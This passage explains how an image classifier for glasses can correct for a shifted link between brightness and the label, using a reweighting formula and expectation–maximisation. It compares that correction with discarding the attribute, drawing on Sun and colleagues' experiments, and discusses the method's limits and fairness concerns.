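P_new(y, b | x)   ∝   P_train(y, b | x) / P_train(y, b)  ×  P_new(y, b)
```

In the blurred dark photograph from the earlier example, the eye region alone gives a probability of 0.6 for glasses, or odds of 1.5. In the training distribution, darkness lowers the odds to 0.53. Dividing by the ratio of the training frequencies of dark pictures, 0.13 with glasses to 0.37 without, returns the odds to 1.5, which is the answer of a classifier that discards brightness. Multiplying by the ratio in the reversed collection, 0.37 to 0.13, then raises the odds to 4.3 and the probability to 0.81. Discarding brightness and adjusting for the reversed collection therefore differ only in this last multiplication.

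Sun and colleagues estimate that factor from unlabelled photographs with expectation–maximisation. This procedure uses the current frequencies to compute the probability of each combination for every photograph, averages those probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats.

In the earlier example of provisional labels, 80% of the labels were correct, and 35.6% of the bright pictures in the reversed collection were labeled "glasses". The procedure starts at the training value, P(glasses | bright) = 0.74. With that value, a bright picture has a 0.92 probability of showing glasses if its provisional label is "glasses" and 0.42 if its label is "no glasses". The weighted average is 0.356 × 0.92 + 0.644 × 0.42 = 0.60, which becomes the new estimate. Further rounds give 0.48, 0.40 and 0.35, and the estimate settles at 0.26, the same as the correction formula gave.

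The two-feature model shows the gain from a perfect estimate. "No link" here means that half of the new pictures follow the old pattern and half follow the reversed one.

| Relation in the new photographs | Brightness used as in training | Brightness discarded | Brightness relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 3.6% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| No link | 14.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Reversed | 24.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |

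Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on coloured digits and on chest X-rays, where the nuisance attribute was the patient's sex. They trained each model on data with a strong link and tested it on 21 test sets, whose links ranged from complete in one direction to complete in the other. The unadapted model got steadily worse as the link weakened and reversed. Models that discarded the attribute performed about equally well on all the test sets, and the adapted model did better than both except where the link was close to zero. On the digits, the adapted model estimated the new frequencies from batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images, and came closer to the best possible result with the larger batches.

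The method can do worse than ordinary training. On a dataset of online comments in which the most common group made up an even larger share of the test data than of the training data, adaptation gave an average accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training benefited from specialising in that group.

Relearning relies on pictures of each combination looking the same in the old and new data. In the four-setting example, bright pictures with glasses come almost entirely from the beach in training, but from the photo booth and the reading room later. If the network's output depends on sand and sky, the correction starts from wrong probabilities. Adding the setting to the attributes would help, but nobody recorded it. The model's probabilities must also be accurate, and those of trained networks often aren't without a separate calibration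 step. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs attribute labels in training, but this hardly matters for brightness.

Discarding brightness works best when the effect of glasses on the picture can be separated from the effect of light. If dim light hides thin frames, a classifier that ignores brightness cannot allow for the fact that a missing frame is weaker evidence of no glasses in a dark picture. Discarding brightness requires no data from the new location, so it suits a website that receives single photographs from anywhere. Relearning is better for an office camera that takes hundreds of pictures a day under the same lights, particularly if the faces are small and the frames are often hard to see.

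Some applications cannot use relearning, even if it is more accurate. Sun and colleagues note that equal-treatment rules may forbid a model from using an attribute such as sex. Brightness can raise a similar problem because, in a photograph of a face, it also varies with skin tone. A classifier that adjusts its answer to brightness could give different answers for two people wearing the same glasses in the same light.
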